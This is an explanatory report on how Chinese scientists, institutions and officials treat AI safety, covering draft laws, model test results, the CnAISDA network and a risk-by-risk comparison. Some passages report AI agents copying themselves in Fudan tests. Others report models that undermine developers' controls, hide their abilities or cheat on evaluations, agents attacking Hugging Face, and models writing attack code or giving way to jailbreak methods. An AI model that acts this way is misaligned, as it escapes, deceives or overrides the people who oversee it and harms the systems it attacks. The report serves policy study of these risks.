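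Zhou Hui, a lawyer at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the two groups that wrote unofficial drafts of an AI law, wants a stronger state response. In an academic essay that Concordia summarised in late 2025, he cites scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligence and proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. He wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power, and admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

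### What the tests have found

Chinese institutions have also begun to measure these risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. In the laboratory's first round of tests, no model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

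Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who later signed the Shanghai statement, reported with colleagues in December 2024 that AI agents built on two open models had created working copies of themselves. An agent running on Meta's Llama did so in 50% of trials, and one running on Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. The agents could carry out the technical steps, but the result is less alarming than it sounds, because both models are free to download and an agent in a laboratory does not have to steal its own files or avoid detection. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes further Chinese work on the risk of self-replication.

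CAICT concentrated on coding models, which can write attack programs as well as useful ones. It tested 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated one "controllable", three low risk, nine medium and two high. Non-experts who asked for attack code got a working program in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to evade their safeguards. These findings are much more specific than anything CAICT published about AGI, which helps to explain its ranking, since measurable dangers are easier to prioritize.

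Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions were less alarmed in late 2025, when they concluded that the models they tested did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. In their test, PACEbench, seven leading models tried to break into simulated networks with several computers and real defences. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past a web firewall. By April 2026, however, the London signatories were writing that advanced systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

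Concordia now runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had released a new version of the platform in July, so some of the rise may reflect changes in the tests.

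Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and identified 11 main research groups. Topics included power-seeking, self-awareness and models' knowledge of biology and chemistry. The effect of this research is harder to establish, and most official testing still has another purpose. CAICT notes that Chinese evaluators mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign evaluators emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

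### China's AI safety network

China has no single counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, represents the country abroad. It appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June, perhaps because it relied on a Carnegie article from that month. Its leaders include Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar who has signed three of the IDAIS statements.

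Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in international discussions. They see a possible conflict between the association's work abroad and leaders' domestic priority of growth through AI. CnAISDA also does some work in China. In July 2025 it released safety commitments for AI developers, which the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss reproduces. The commitments include assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and disclosing research findings to the public.

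Paul Triolo, in the same Asia Society collection as Graylin, describes how Chinese institutions divide the work on AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and test platforms, which gives it engineering knowledge that an outside evaluator would struggle to acquire. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's institute and Xue Lan's group at Tsinghua work on which risks matter and how governments should deal with them. Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute.

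The network's main weakness is legal. Triolo sees little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that a bad result would stop the release. Without such powers, much depends on what developers choose to do. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would judge.

Concordia's newsletter gives some signs that developers are doing more than Graylin found in July. In September and October 2026 it reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. These measures all concern misuse or general safety work, which fits Graylin's broader point that Chinese actors address shared dangers such as cyberattacks more readily than loss of control.

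### Risk by risk

| Risk | What researchers say | What official texts say |
|---|---|---|
| Deception by models | Some models already undermine their developers' controls (IDAIS, 2025); sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" (Yao) | Some models hide their abilities or underperform in tests (TC260, 2026); not among the risks Xi listed in July 2026 |
| Self-replication | No copying without human approval (IDAIS, 2024); two open models managed it in tests (Fudan) | Nobody can rule out that future AI will copy itself (TC260, 2024) |
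| Human misuse | Small groups will gain some state-level cyber capabilities within a year; biology comes next (IDAIS, 2026) | "Abuse and malicious use" (Xi); cyberattacks and espionage (Chen Yixin); AI and dual-use chemicals (State Council white paper, 2025) |
| Loss of control | Possible existential risk (IDAIS); governments should be able to halt dangerous systems (Zhou Hui) | AI must always stay under human control (Xi); a technical fault and a possible secondary risk (TC260); medium-low priority (CAICT) |
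| Jobs | AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years (DeepSeek researcher) | A secondary risk (TC260) |
| Content and social stability | A minor theme; the 2023 signatories mention misinformation | First on Chen Yixin's list; binding targets in Chongqing; rules on AI that imitates people |

Researchers and officials agree most about misuse. The State Council's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, says risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals are "increasingly prominent". Concordia believes it is the first document directly from the central government to highlight this risk. But the white paper's sections on biological and cyber issues do not mention AI-driven risks, although scientists regard these as more urgent than the chemical ones. Officials may have chosen chemicals because China had just helped host an international workshop on the subject.

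Researchers and officials differ most on content control. Rules on what chatbots may tell users affect every Chinese developer, and the state has also banned virtual partners for minors, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. The joint statements barely mention these rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that foreigners who look for common ground on catastrophic risk can overlook content control. It argues that key parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

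Researchers and officials both list jobs among the dangers, but they have changes of different sizes in mind. In their 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer find that TC260's 2025 framework includes employment and social order among its concerns. Officials write about managing AI's effect on employment, which assumes that most people will still have work, but the DeepSeek researcher did not make that assumption.

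### Whether the scientists' phrases reach official texts

The strongest case that researchers influenced officials concerns self-replication. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories wrote about AI that copies itself and seeks power, and took the text to officials. Six months later, TC260's first framework included a scenario with both. However, the drafters could have found these ideas elsewhere, since foreign researchers had discussed them for years and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. The Venice statement cannot have been a source, because Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* dates the framework to 9 September 2024, one day after the Venice meeting ended.

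Other phrases appeared in official speeches before they appeared in the scientists' joint statements. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world needed "effective risk warning and response mechanisms", that risks beyond human control must not occur, and that people must be able to "press the stop button". That was three months before the first IDAIS meeting and more than a year before the Venice signatories asked for emergency institutions, so Xi did not need to borrow the idea from them when he called for early warning and emergency response in 2025. But Zeng Yi also addressed the Security Council in July 2023, so scientists may have influenced officials before the joint statements.

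The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good. When Xi used the similar phrase "international public good" the following April, he was describing AI itself, because of the benefits it could bring poorer countries.

The Shanghai statement warned about deception 14 months before TC260 described models that cheat on their evaluations, so scientists could again have influenced officials. But in those months companies published many examples of such behaviour, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. TC260 would probably have added the passage without any statement from scientists.

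Researchers also take their language from officials. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report, written with about 40 experts, for the November 2025 World Internet Conference. The Chinese text, *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系*, uses 内生风险 ("inherent risks"), the same term as TC260's framework of the year before. In April 2026 a Chinese science group repeated two standard official formulas in an initiative on AI governance. According to China Daily, the group praised China for balancing development and security and asked for respect for different "social systems".

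The conference report also contains ideas that leaders have not taken up. Its contributors wrote that AI threatens "even human survival" and called for international protocols for halting dangerous experiments. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not discuss its safety.

Official positions are better evidence of influence than dates. Zhou Bowen chairs an official working group on AI safety standards, and its vice-chairs come from the police, the national cyber-emergency team and a ministry think tank, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In that post, he can help write the technical rules. Even so, Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that much of the academic debate seemed to have little effect on policy. Both can be true if scientists shape standards while leaders decide whether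 a law is needed. Proving influence would require evidence that the Chinese system rarely publishes, such as successive drafts of a document with the comments that changed them.

### Who signs, and for whom

The lists of signatories partly support the objection that these are a small group of senior people whom organisers chose for dialogue with foreigners, and that their statements reveal little about Chinese science. About 25 people based in China signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, and Yao signed all five. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a separate list by the research group FAR.AI, confirms his first three signatures. The companies represented include Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, but nobody signed for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot or MiniMax. China Media Project says the Party's goals for AI severely constrain individual scientists and companies, so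 a signatory may be saying only what the state permits.

However, the same worries appear in work for Chinese readers. Zhou Hui published his "safety valve" in an academic journal, and Xiao Xi of Jilin University wrote in another that models with their safeguards removed could help terrorists obtain dangerous biological materials. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the World AI Conference in July about loss of control. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, then the heads of two state-backed laboratories, among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety, and notes that Western media cover them less than others.

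The small number of people involved matters less if the purpose is to keep governments talking. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy writes that such exchanges seldom make headlines but reduce misjudgement while other channels between China and the United States weaken. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and credits Pugwash with helping to bring about several arms-control treaties. Pugwash also began with a few eminent people. But those treaties came about because both governments eventually wanted them, and Beijing has not yet told its own developers at what point they must stop.
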